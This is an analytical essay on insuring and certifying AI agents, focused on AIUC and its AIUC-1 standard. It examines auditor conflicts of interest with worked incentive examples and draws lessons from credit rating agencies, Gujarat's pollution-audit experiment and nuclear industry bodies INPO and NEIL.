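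Sellers (2026), in *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*, reported in October that Daniel Elechiguerra had founded Harbor, a newer rival, with three Stanford classmates. It is unclear whether Harbor writes a standard, who tests the agents, or which carrier would pay claims. Of the four companies, only AIUC clearly combines a public standard, an audit and insurance.

### Do certified agents cause fewer losses?

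The accounts of AIUC's business described above contain no claims figures for certified agents or for similar uncertified ones. ElevenLabs reports how many tests its agents took, but not what happened to them afterward. There is therefore still no direct evidence for AIUC's central promise that agents which meet its standard will cause fewer or smaller losses.

The first policy is less than a year old, so this is not surprising. Suppose that 20% of uncertified vendors have a claim each year and that certification reduces this to 15%. Researchers would need to follow about 900 vendors in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC has far fewer publicly announced customers than that.

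Trout and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from cyber insurance. The most successful quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes to claims, consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the most and least successful quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks increased. Trout and colleagues conclude that careful selection of customers, required safeguards and advice all reduced claims.

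However, ranking insurers by their losses guarantees a gap between the best and the worst, and a few very large claims could widen it by chance. Ranking insurers by how strict their requirements were and then comparing their losses would be more convincing. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers may have refused the companies with the worst security, just as the factory mutuals avoided dangerous mills. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurance improves security, partly because insured companies may be more willing to pay ransoms, which encourages more attacks.

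A comparison of certified and uncertified AI vendors would have the same weakness, since careful vendors are more likely to seek a certificate. AIUC and its carriers could get better evidence by checking whether agents with higher test scores later had fewer claims for the same amount of work. They could also compare each vendor's losses before and after it fixed the problems the audit found. They would have to count small losses too, because a vendor may absorb a $20,000 mistake without reporting it to its insurer.

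## Conflicts of interest, and what credit ratings and pollution audits show about them

Buyers have to rely on AIUC's judgment until claims data show whether certified agents fail less often. But AIUC earns more when it passes an agent than when it refuses one. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Lenny Zeltser discusses the objection in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and considers it the most consequential question about the standard. He adds that vendors choose their own auditors.

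AIUC could be lenient without breaking any published rule. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not said what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test, so it could give a valued customer months to fix the problem and a less valued one a week. AIUC also helps some customers prepare for certification. Rajiv Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that its smallest customer had two or three employees at the start, and that AIUC worked closely with them to install safeguards and fix faults its tests had found. That help probably made the agent safer, but AIUC then had to judge the results of its own advice. UL's engineers gave manufacturers similar advice around 1920, but a council of outsiders could still refuse the label.

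AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too. The podcast's host, an investor in AIUC, asked how it would avoid the fate of the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Rune Kvist answered that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game," while a rating agency like Moody's risked only its customers' trust.

### When passing a bad agent pays

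Whether the founders are right depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear. Suppose a vendor offers a certifier $50,000 for a certificate and would then buy a policy with a premium of $200,000, on which the certifier earns a 15% commission, or $30,000. The tests suggest that the agent will cause $500,000 of insured losses a year. If the certifier refuses the agent, the vendor goes elsewhere. If *s* is the share of losses that the certifier bears, passing the agent pays whenever:

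$50,000 + $30,000 > *s* × $500,000

If the certifier considers only money, it should therefore pass the agent unless it bears more than 16% of the loss. It would expect to pay $50,000 and still come out $30,000 ahead if its share were 10%, but to pay $100,000 and lose a net $20,000 if its share were 20%.

Charging the fee whether or not the agent passes would help, because only the commission would then depend on the result. A 6% share of the loss would then be enough to make the certifier refuse certification. Kvist described a similar arrangement, in which the vendor commits for a year after a preliminary review. But a vendor that fails has little reason to pay again the next year, so AIUC would still lose later fees by being strict.

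AIUC bears none of the loss directly, because its partner insurers pay the claims. The founders' reply therefore depends on the indirect costs of a bad decision. The first is a reduction in the profit-linked commission that Dattani described. Suppose AIUC receives 20% of the carrier's profit on its policies instead of the ordinary commission. The carrier makes $2 million a year on AIUC's other customers, so AIUC gets $400,000. The bad agent would add $200,000 in premiums and $500,000 in claims, cutting the carrier's profit by $300,000. AIUC's share would fall by $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 fee, so AIUC should refuse the agent.

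The result changes if the losses are rare and very large. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is still $500,000 a year. In a year without a disaster, the extra premium raises AIUC's share of the profit by $40,000. In a disaster year, AIUC loses its whole $400,000 share but no more, because the carrier pays the claim. On average, AIUC gains about $36,000 a year by insuring the agent, in addition to its fee. A profit share also stops discouraging AIUC from insuring bad customers once the carrier is losing money on AIUC's policies, because AIUC's share is already zero and another bad customer can't reduce it.

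Reputation is a better deterrent to rare disasters. If AIUC's future business is worth $20 million and a disaster would end it, a 1 in 100 chance of one costs AIUC $200,000 on average, far more than it would earn from the vendor. But this works only if the public learns that AIUC certified the agent and AIUC's managers care enough about business several years away. Reputation does much less to prevent small mistakes that vendors quietly absorb. And when the vendor of a certified agent buys no insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation. Kvist himself thought that trust alone had not been enough to restrain Moody's.

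The carrier has the most to lose. In the example with steady losses and an ordinary commission, it would collect $200,000 and pay out $530,000, so it has good reason to cap the policies AIUC can sell without its approval and to inspect AIUC's files. But those files would be mostly AIUC's own test results, so a carrier wanting an independent check would have to pay someone else to repeat some of the tests.

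The most direct remedy is for AIUC to bear part of each loss. A 16% share of a $50 million claim would be $8 million, which a company that has reportedly raised $40 million could pay, though not often. A milder option is to hold back AIUC's commission for several years and deduct later losses from it. Either change would make the founders' reply much more convincing, but it would slow AIUC's growth.

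### What credit ratings show

Most credit rating agencies use the same issuer-pays model as UL. A company that borrows by selling bonds chooses and pays the agency that rates how likely it is to repay. Zeltser calls this the closest precedent for AIUC-1 and says it contributed to inflated ratings before 2008.

Some of the best evidence comes from inside a single rating agency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a study by Griffin and Tang of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds. One team at the agency handled the business of issuing ratings, while another monitored the securities internally. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency had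 the expertise to produce better ratings than it sold.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Researchers could run a similar test on AIUC-1 by having a laboratory paid by buyers test agents that AIUC has certified. If the laboratory found more faults than AIUC did, mainly in the agents of AIUC's largest customers, that would suggest favoritism.

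Competition could make the problem worse, because a borrower who dislikes one agency's rating can threaten to go to another. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Those ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

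Later research conflicts with part of this. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that had higher ratings for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and how high ratings were. The evidence on ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seemed lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

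The research therefore gives stronger support to worries about who pays for ratings and audits than to worries about competition. It does not refute the AIUC founders' reply, because rating agencies did not share in losses on the bonds they rated. But it applies directly to AIUC-1's auditors, whom vendors choose and pay, and to AIUC's own decisions about agents that nobody insures.

Reforms of the rating agencies left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, which made their fees less dependent on a favorable result. But Duflo and colleagues, writing in 2013, knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested one.

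### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they allowed the regulator to ban firms that filed false reports.

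Factories could shop for a favorable report. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that one could cost as little as $200. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

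- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their measurements matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

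Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with 73% just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

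The new system cut that rate of false reports by about 80%. Audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39% of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

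The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Nonexperimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues explain why each change might fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win work even with some rechecks. If nobody rechecked the measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little might skip the measurements.

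AIUC-1 resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one.

| | Old system | Experiment | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The vendor |
| Who pays the auditor | The factory | A central pool | The vendor |
| Independent rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of measurements | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None announced for auditors |

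One important difference is that AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor cannot look for a more lenient tester among the accredited auditors. AIUC also repeats its tests every quarter, but the repeats are not independent checks, because anything that made AIUC lenient the first time could do so again.

AIUC could copy most of the Gujarat system. It could assign auditors at random, pay them from a pool that every vendor pays into, and have another laboratory repeat a fifth of its tests. If repeating the tests on one agent cost $10,000, the rechecks would add only $2,000 to the average cost of a certificate. Rechecking might also be easier than in Gujarat, because a laboratory can send an agent the same questions again within hours.

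Random assignment would take vendors more time. Sensiba notes that companies with an ISO 42001 certificate can reuse some of that work for AIUC-1 and pursue the two in parallel. A firm that handles both already knows the company, while a randomly assigned auditor would have to learn about it from scratch. But using one firm for both also worsens the conflict of interest, because an auditor who fails a client's agent might lose all of that client's business.

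### Who could pay and supervise instead

A pool run by AIUC would make the auditors more independent of vendors, but not of AIUC. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible sources of money, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy. It describes insurers as natural employers of auditors because insurers need accurate information about risk, but recommends no single funding model because there is so little evidence. Dattani and Cristian Trout of AIUC are among the paper's many co-authors.

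Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for favorable ones. They would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Disclosure is easy but weak, since a buyer who learns of a conflict still has to guess how much it affected the result. Their stronger proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

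As a simpler first step, AIUC could stop accrediting auditors itself. ANAB, an American accreditation body, already approves firms, including Sensiba, to certify companies under ISO 42001. A similar body could do the same for AIUC-1, and it would not lose insurance commissions by suspending a lenient auditor.

Trout and colleagues, AIUC's own researchers, propose that advisory bodies write the standards and accredit the auditors. Carriers and managing general agents (MGAs) would then use the audit reports to decide whom to insure. AIUC intends to be an MGA, but it also writes standards and accredits auditors.

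If all the jobs were separated, the body that wrote the standard would sell no insurance and so would lose nothing when certified agents failed. The most promising compromise is for the carrier, which pays the claims, to hire the technical testers, while a separate body writes the standard and receives the carriers' claims data. Similarly, Hartford's boiler inspectors worked for the company that paid for explosions, and some of the engineers who wrote the national boiler code came from outside the insurance industry.

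### Strict rules as a reason not to pay

A carrier that controls the tests could misuse them to deny a claim after a loss. Suppose Pellow's policy requires it to meet the whole standard at all times. After the 3,000 false refund promises, the carrier's investigators find that Pellow kept some approval records for eleven months instead of a year. The missing records had nothing to do with the false promises, but the carrier refuses to pay Pellow's $400,000 claim. A carrier can find a broken requirement more easily when the standard has more of them.

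AIUC could also gain if the carrier refused a claim. With a 20% share of the carrier's profit, it would earn $80,000 if the carrier avoided a $400,000 claim. The profit share is supposed to make AIUC careful before a loss, but it could also make AIUC less willing to support a claim afterward. Quarterly revisions to the standard increase the risk of a refusal, because a vendor that met the January edition might not meet the one in force when its agent fails in September.

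Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's insurance partners had never failed to pay a claim. But in the same interview he recalled that insurers and their customers had spent years suing each other over whether older policies covered cyber losses. A vendor should rely on the wording of its policy instead of the insurer's reputation.

Better policy wording could remove most of this conflict. The policy could name the edition of the standard that applies for the whole year, and let the carrier refuse a claim only if the vendor broke a requirement and that contributed to the loss. An outside expert, not AIUC, would settle disputes about the cause. Vendors might then take less care over requirements that seem unlikely to matter, but quarterly tests could catch some of those lapses, and the carrier could still cancel or decline to renew the policy.

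### Lax rules as a way to win customers

Before a loss, competition can push insurers to make their audits easier. Testudo planned to sell AI insurance without lengthy audits. If it offers coverage and prices similar to AIUC's, AIUC will have to persuade vendors that its certificate is worth the work of an audit, or make the audit easier.

Insurers may take years to discover that their rules are too lax. An insurer that ignores a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a ruinous loss has a 77% chance of avoiding one for five years. Meanwhile, its low prices look justified, and a more careful rival loses customers. Investors in a startup may also want it to grow before the losses appear. Kvist has predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents, according to Fortune.

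Underwriters may already be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that underwriters are too relaxed.

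Publishing each certifier's pass rate, and later the losses from the agents it passed, would help buyers and carriers recognize lenient certifiers. A shared minimum standard would do more, and reinsurers are well placed to set one because they cover many competing carriers. A carrier that ignored the standard would have to keep more of the risk itself. But reinsurers also compete for business, so they could relax a standard that has no legal force when insurance is cheap and customers are scarce.

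### A standard that shuts out rivals

A shared minimum standard would give great power to whoever wrote it. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage carriers to recognize certain standards when assessing customers, and possibly require them as a condition of coverage. They also want governments to recognize effective private standards in guidance or purchasing rules. AIUC would gain a lot if AIUC-1 were one of those standards.

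If AIUC's certificate became the only one, a vendor that wanted to buy insurance from Armilla, AIUC's competitor, would first need a certificate from AIUC. AIUC would learn the weaknesses of the vendor's AI agent before Armilla did and could offer the vendor its own policy first. It could also charge, for example, $50,000 for a certificate alone but $20,000 for one sold with insurance, so a vendor that chose Armilla's policy would pay $30,000 more for its certificate.

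Vendors could use the standard against their competitors too. Mindgard lists UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on AIUC-1, and both hold certificates. Companies that build agents know which safeguards work, so AIUC has good reason to consult them. But a vendor might also recommend a safeguard it already has to disadvantage a smaller rival that lacks it.

The danger is small for now because few companies have the certificate and vendors can buy insurance without it. Mindgard also expects competing standards, most likely from NIST. If AIUC-1 becomes a requirement, AIUC should have to charge the same price whichever insurer the vendor chooses, and get the vendor's permission before using test results to sell insurance. Regulators could let other laboratories issue certificates, as OSHA did with UL's standards. They would then need rechecks like those in Gujarat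 to discourage vendors from seeking out the most lenient laboratory.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

An insurer also has little reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim, as UL's history with asbestos suggests. Suppose a shopping agent steers a million customers toward slightly worse products, costing each $5. The total harm would be $5 million, but few customers would notice and almost none would sue. An insurer would save more money by preventing a single $100,000 data leak.

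Trout and colleagues accept that some disasters are too large for ordinary insurance policies: the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and a loss of control over AI systems. They suggest special arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, new liability rules and government backing. Until those exist, an insurer has little financial reason to pay for tests aimed at such disasters.

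AIUC-1 includes requirements about harm to society, which go beyond what an insurer strictly needs. But according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company can "implement or document" its guardrails against catastrophic misuse, so a written description might be enough. An insurer's incentives could explain why this requirement is weaker than the ones on hallucinations, which AIUC tests directly. A more innocent explanation is that most customer-service agents have little to do with weapons, and catastrophic misuse is difficult to test for. The founders seem to take such dangers seriously. Early in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist raised the possibility of terrorists using AI to create viruses.

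Consumer groups and public health experts could help write the standard, which would be cheap and would bring neglected harms to AIUC's attention, but they would have little power if AIUC could overrule them. Changing the law would have more effect. If customers could sue together over many small losses, insurers would have to pay for some of those losses and so would have a reason to prevent them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for making insurance compulsory, but even a compulsory policy pays only for harms that the law recognizes. For harms that liability law cannot cover, governments would have to require safeguards directly.

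### AIUC's ties to Anthropic

AIUC also has close ties to Anthropic, one of the companies whose models its customers use. Kvist used to work there. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, invested in AIUC, according to Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*. Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was "deeply involved" in shaping AIUC-1. AIUC advertised in Schellman's announcement that experts from Anthropic had founded it.

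These ties could matter when AIUC tests agents built on competing models. If an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude and one that runs on an OpenAI model fail equally often, AIUC might be tempted to judge the first more leniently. Anthropic also sells its own coding agent, so it could benefit from rules that its competitors find hard to meet.

The ties could also affect who pays for a faulty model. A carrier that paid for such a failure could try to recover the money from the model's developer, and it would have the lawyers to do so. The exclusion for model failures that AIUC's researchers recommend leaves vendors like Pellow, which have less money, to pursue the developer themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from that exclusion, and an employee of each company co-wrote the paper by Trout and colleagues.

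None of this shows that Anthropic influenced AIUC's decisions. Accumulation risk gives insurers a good independent reason for the exclusion, and many of the other co-authors work for insurers and brokers. Someone who has worked at an AI developer may also know better than most where its models fail. Kvist has also criticized his former employer, telling Fortune that safety could not be left to companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose voluntary commitments were already weakening.

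AIUC could reduce the suspicion by publishing its test results for each underlying model. Outsiders could then check whether it passes agents built on Claude with higher failure rates than it allows for other agents. People with a financial interest in Anthropic could also stay out of decisions about Anthropic's models and those of its competitors.

Those steps might be enough while AIUC certifies only agents. But Dattani has said the same method of checking policies and testing safeguards could be used on the developers of the underlying models. AIUC would then be judging Anthropic, which one of AIUC's investors helped found, and Anthropic would need a different certifier for the result to be credible.

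## Nuclear power: an insurer and an industry body that raise the cost of staying outside

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards and to obey stricter federal rules as well. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets performance objectives, inspects plants and grades them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures the plants against damage, was founded in 1980, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*.

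INPO and NEIL make it very hard for any company to run a nuclear plant without letting its peers inspect it. They do not restrict membership to the safest companies.

### How INPO grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and produced one of the most detailed accounts of it. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years.

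An inspection team had about 20 people. A third worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. There they examined maintenance, engineering and training, and watched the staff work in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to focus only on ticking boxes. It passed on useful lessons to other plants without naming the plant they came from.

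INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1, and 10 to 15% were 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others might offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the rest.

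INPO could also press a company much harder. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO sent more inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order the plant shut. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports. INPO achieved this only with the NRC's help.

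Each utility paid INPO according to the number of reactors it owned, so INPO's income, unlike AIUC's, did not depend on its verdicts. But INPO's directors were mostly chief executives of the companies it graded.

### What NEIL does with the grades

NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but could not take copies. NEIL then charged lower premiums to sites with top grades.

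It is unclear how much a better INPO grade lowers a plant's premium. Trout and colleagues' figure of up to about 40% refers to nuclear insurers' engineering reports, not to INPO's grades, and the Deepwater Horizon commission gives no percentage. Even a 40% difference might not be much money for a utility. *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), which was sent to the NRC, includes NEIL's 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. The plant paid $4.785 million a year for up to $1.5 billion of coverage, so 40% of its premium would be about $1.9 million. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million was also about $1.9 million for every two reactors. The largest plausible discount on this policy would therefore have roughly covered the plant's INPO dues.

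Losing coverage altogether would be far worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and clean up a reactor after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. An owner that NEIL dropped would have to find another way to satisfy the regulator or risk having to close its plant, whereas an AI vendor that AIUC refuses can try another insurer.

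Accounts differ on whether NEIL's members must belong to INPO. Trout (2024) writes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that they must. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes an exception, under which an owner that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No owner had tried this, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending the coverage of any owner that did.

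The South Texas policy fits the commission's version better. It ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the owner's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days. An owner that reports the change in time keeps its coverage at first, but NEIL's board can cancel any policy with 60 days' notice, so INPO membership is close to compulsory in practice.

NEIL also has its own safety requirements and can inspect plants. If an owner breaks a mandatory requirement, NEIL can raise the premium or the deductible, or suspend coverage for the property affected. If NEIL finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the owner to take equipment out of service. If the owner refuses, NEIL can suspend coverage immediately. It can also suspend coverage when the NRC orders a reactor shut. An owner that gets a rating of 5 from INPO has to tell NEIL within seven days and pay any extra premium.

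The policy makes it harder for NEIL to use a trivial breach to avoid paying a claim. Even after coverage is suspended over a broken requirement, NEIL must pay for otherwise covered damage if the owner can prove that the breach had nothing to do with it, though this can be difficult after a serious accident. An owner that disagrees with NEIL can ask five employees of other members for a nonbinding opinion, and then go to arbitration.

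### The Price-Anderson Act

NEIL mainly covers the owners' own losses. Claims from the public fall under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the act clarified who was liable, made insurance compulsory and committed the government to cover some losses above the insured amount. In return, insurers pooled their money in American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association that now also reinsures NEIL's property coverage for all American nuclear plants.

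Under the act, each site now carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute, whether or not they were involved. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, calls this an "industry retrospective rating plan," because the owners pay most or all of the premium only after an accident. Together, the two layers provide more than $16 billion. Above that, Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more.

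The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says that after an accident, reactor owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. With 95 reactors covered, the industry would pay up to about $2.3 billion a year and take almost seven years to pay the full amount. A company with ten reactors could owe $247 million a year for an accident at another company's plant. Spreading out the payments protects owners from bankruptcy, but victims might have to wait for their money.

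NEIL can also charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after a large loss. For the South Texas Project, that maximum would have been $47.85 million. According to the insurance rating company AM Best (2025), NEIL has never done so. AM Best also reported in a June 2026 release that NEIL has enough capital to pay two full-limit losses. After Three Mile Island, the liability insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, a small fraction of today's first layer. The owners therefore have good reason to worry about each other's plants, although they have rarely had to pay for each other's mistakes.

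Some of the act's early charges did nothing for safety. The government charged a fee for its own promise to cover losses, set at a fixed rate multiplied by each plant's maximum power output (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). An owner could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully. ANI, by contrast, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adds surcharges to the premiums of those that do badly.

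In a 2025 article, Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals, whose members have reason to watch each other and share what they learn. ANI is an exception because investor-owned insurers back it. It insures only the nuclear industry and has a monopoly on some compulsory coverage, so no competitor can win over a plant that ANI has helped make safer. Trout concludes that AI developers would need a similar specialist insurer with a monopoly, ideally a mutual. He works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

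### Did nuclear plants become safer?

American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2010 than in the early 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission also reports a sixfold improvement in a measure of radiation safety since the 1980s. INPO's high grades are weaker evidence, because INPO awards them itself.

Since the Three Mile Island meltdown, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without another. By the 3/*n* rule used above for AIUC's tests, the chance of a meltdown could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of about 100 reactors would average one meltdown every 13 years. The record is reassuring, but it is too short to show that meltdowns are as rare as the public might want.

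The fleet's record since 1979 suggests that plants have been safer than insurers expected. In 1981, researchers calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers put the chance of serious core damage at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, while a well-known government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 400, the fleet should have had about ten such accidents since 1979. Either plants became much safer or the premiums overstated the danger, perhaps because insurers added a margin for uncertainty.

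It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO or NEIL. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. The NRC, which could close plants, also tightened its rules after the accident. Owners had become more experienced, and they had their own reasons to avoid emergency shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies, which makes it difficult to credit any one of them.

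There is better evidence that the inspectors could tell good plants from bad ones. Trout notes that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from INPO. The ratings probably measured something real, although inspectors who talk to each other may share the same mistakes. Researchers could learn more by checking whether plants that got a bad grade from INPO then improved faster than other plants with similar NRC records, but they would need the grades, which INPO keeps confidential.

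### Secrecy and self-regulation

INPO showed its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, and to NEIL on its visits. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. People who lived near a plant could not find out its grade.

Secrecy may make plant managers more honest with inspectors, because a manager is more likely to admit that operators ignored an alarm if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy also means the public has to trust INPO to act when a plant is dangerous. At Peach Bottom, neighbors could not have used INPO's reports to demand faster action.

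The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticized both INPO and the NRC for inspecting plants without enough rigor or skepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The shared liability reduces this conflict of interest, since a lenient inspection could cost every utility money. Some conflict remains because all the utilities would save money if INPO relaxed an expensive rule that none of them liked.

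The Deepwater Horizon commission admired INPO but concluded that industry self-policing could only supplement government regulation. It cited a voluntary program, begun in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which ran the program, ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed."

The commission also warned against letting a lobbying group write safety rules. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, and an industry representative said the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator." The commission wanted any oil industry version of INPO to be completely separate from the institute. The same reasoning would apply to an AI industry group that lobbied against regulation while inspecting its own members.

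### Which conditions hold for frontier developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Both carry a risk of rare but enormous accidents, but frontier developers lack most of the conditions that made the nuclear arrangement work.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A few similar companies | 26 utilities in 2010, using a few known designs | Few companies, but close rivals whose products change quickly |
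| Fear that one accident would hurt all | Strong after Three Mile Island | Plausible, but a rival might also gain |
| Compulsory liability coverage | Since 1957 | No |
| Owners pay for each other's losses | Yes, under the act and through NEIL | No |
| A regulator that can shut them down | The NRC | No comparable American licensing agency |

There are few AI developers, so it would be easy to gather their chief executives in one room, but inspections would be harder. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, so an AI equivalent might send OpenAI's engineers to study Anthropic's unreleased models. Oil executives wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims, and officials expected oil companies to be reluctant to share trade secrets. AI developers could worry about both antitrust claims and trade secrets. They could hire permanent inspectors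 instead, but would then lose some of the peer pressure and exchange of ideas that made INPO effective.

Frontier developers might also fear a rival's accident less than utilities did. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the whole American nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster on that scale would similarly damage every frontier developer, citing the public's existing dislike of AI. But after a smaller accident, such as a data leak, customers could move to another developer within days, whereas most utilities in 1979 could not take each other's customers. Trout also thinks overconfident founders and the race for market share weaken developers' reasons to invest in safety.

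A mutual insurer for AI developers could make them pay for each other's losses, but its members would have to agree on what counted as a loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over how to define an insurable "AI incident" and how much coverage different incidents need. A reactor accident happens at a known site with a known owner, but if criminals used several companies' models to plan a cyberattack, it might be unclear which developer to attribute the attack to.

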